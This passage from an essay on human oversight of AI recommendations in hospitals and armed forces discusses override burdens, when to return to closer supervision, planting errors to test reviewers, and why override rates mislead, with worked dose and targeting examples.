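Making AI recommendations easier to refuse mostly helps restore people's authority to intervene. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) recommends that hospitals let clinicians override AI without unnecessary paperwork and treat questioning it as normal. She notes that some hospitals monitor overrides, and clinicians there may feel they have to explain more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. A safeguard that requires a written reason for every override can therefore make overseers more likely to defer to the AI.

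Removing all the effort and blame involved in overriding a system would also be a mistake. The reviewer in the earlier example, who weighed blame against effort, needed to be more than 60 percent sure that the system was wrong before she overrode it. If her employer halves both the effort and the blame for a wrong override, she needs to be only 40 percent sure. That threshold is reasonable for a request to wait until the patient has been weighed, because a short delay does little harm, but it is too low for cancelling a treatment that the patient urgently needs. Hospitals and armies should therefore give the strongest protection to people who ask for a pause.

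Junior staff may need the most support. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, an actor playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade each of the 38 physicians to change their mind about one unsafe recommendation. Only two, both junior, gave in and let the treatment go ahead. Junior physicians also asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior physicians. Being allowed to ask for a second opinion does little to help them at night if nobody is available to give one.

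Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to name one person as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended force. This could make that person more willing to object, provided they can also delay the attack. Otherwise, the rule only determines in advance who will be blamed.

### When to return to closer supervision

Organisations often loosen supervision as a system performs well over time, as Utah does with its prescribing pilots. They also need to set rules for tightening it again before anyone has a reason to make excuses. AMIA proposes a "learning loop", in which an organisation specifies who monitors performance, who manages updates and who is responsible when the model changes.

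Suppose a hospital expects one error per 100 prescriptions and has a physician check 100 every week. It could go back to having physicians approve prescriptions in advance whenever she finds four or more errors in a week. If the system is still working as expected, she will find that many by chance in only about 2 percent of weeks. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, she has a 74 percent chance of finding that many in the first week. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. The rule works only if the hospital still has physicians available to approve the prescriptions.

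A change of use should also trigger a review, even if nothing has gone wrong. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give the example of Maven, which began as a video analysis tool that operators later adapted for targeting. The original legal review may not cover the new purpose. They also argue that one review before deployment is not enough for software that keeps changing.

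### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organisation can plant errors to test whether people still catch them. Airport security software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then shows a message saying that the weapon was not real. A hospital could plant a wrong dose, as long as a pharmacist who knows about the test can stop it from reaching a patient. An army would have to plant errors in exercises or in copies of old target files.

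The planted errors should resemble real ones. Extreme doses are too easy to catch. The set should also include silent failures, such as a missing warning, and independent experts should agree that every item in the set is an error. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion to the intensive-care simulation, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93 percent of the researchers' ratings of doses as safe or unsafe. Testers can also plant bad explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses, without telling the doctors, to see how this affected their decisions.

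A useful test measures the share of planted errors that people catch, the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, and how long they take to stop an action. The time should run until the action has stopped, not just until someone presses the button. The average time can be misleading. Suppose a crew has six minutes to stop an attack. In eight out of ten drills, the crew stops it in two minutes, but in the other two the radio fails and the crew takes 15 minutes. The average is 4.6 minutes, which is within the limit even though the crew was too late in two of the ten drills.

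Small tests reveal very little about how many errors people catch. If a hospital's reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 36 to 81 percent, so the hospital cannot tell whether they miss a fifth of errors or nearly two-thirds. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with missing one error in six.

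If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the confidence interval for the share caught narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. To have a good chance of showing that a new screen raises that share from 60 to 75 percent, testers need about 150 planted errors with each version. They can spread these errors over many reviewers and several months, which also keeps them rare enough to resemble ordinary work. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, the 300 errors require 30,000 cases. A national screening programme could supply that many, but small hospitals would have to pool their results.

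The errors that reviewers fail to stop can show a hospital what to fix. Suppose eight wrong doses got through. In five cases the reviewer never opened the patient's record, in two the reviewer opened it and accepted the dose, and in one the reviewer objected too late. The hospital should then change what the screen shows before it pays for training.

Armed forces should run such tests under time pressure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want realistic simulated "military ranges", mainly to test how the AI behaves, but the officers who have to catch its errors should take part as well. A NATO symposium on human control in information warfare called for robust ways to measure that control and raised the concern that human factors would become "the first victim of speed (again)".

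### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Many organisations count how often staff override the system, because their software already records it, but this count doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones. Here are two hypothetical wards, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| Ward | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
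| A | 100 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 96 | 98 |

Both wards have an override rate of 9.8 percent, but ward A's staff catch most of the errors, while ward B's staff catch almost none and overturn many good decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that people can rely on AI too little as well as too much.

A very low override rate is hard to interpret, since it may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. The rate also leaves out cases in which the system flagged nothing and the person took no action. American rules on cervical smears address this gap by requiring laboratories to re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that staff have read as negative. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because staff could meet it by rejecting harmless recommendations. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may be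 the first sign that the system or its users have changed.

### The dose and the house

In the blood thinner case, the software could prompt the doctor to estimate the patient's weight before it shows a dose. The doctor can see that the patient is slight, so she would enter 55 kilograms, and the software would show that this conflicts with the recorded 92. It would then block the full dose until someone weighed the patient. The doctor could put the order on hold without calling her senior colleague, and a nurse could weigh the patient while the doctor saw the next one. The bedside scanner would reject the old order.

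In the targeting case, the screen could show the date of each piece of evidence, and a rule could forbid the strike without pictures from the past hour. Finding the pictures would still take twenty minutes and the aircraft would still have only six, but the lack of time would now stop the strike instead of letting it go ahead. The drawback is that if the house really is a command post, the fighters inside may escape and kill people elsewhere.

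The table gives invented probabilities for each step, to show how the weak points move.

| Step | Dose, before | Dose, after | Target, before | Target, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Judging | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Time | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Authority | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Means | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Error stopped | 7% | 54% | Under 1% | 29% |

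The weakest step is still noticing that the dose is wrong. A tired doctor may glance at the record and enter 92 as her own estimate, and a busy nurse may copy the same number into the box for the measured weight. A built-in bed scale that sends the weight straight to the record would prevent the nurse from copying the number, but the hospital would have to buy one for every bed.

Authority is now the weakest step in the house example. The officer's commander wants more approvals and can waive the rule about recent pictures, much as senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. The army could require someone outside his chain of command to approve each waiver separately, with a written reason. If that raised the authority step from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of stopping the strike would rise from 29 to 47 percent. Commanders would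 probably resist, because on a busy day the person approving waivers would control how fast they could fight.
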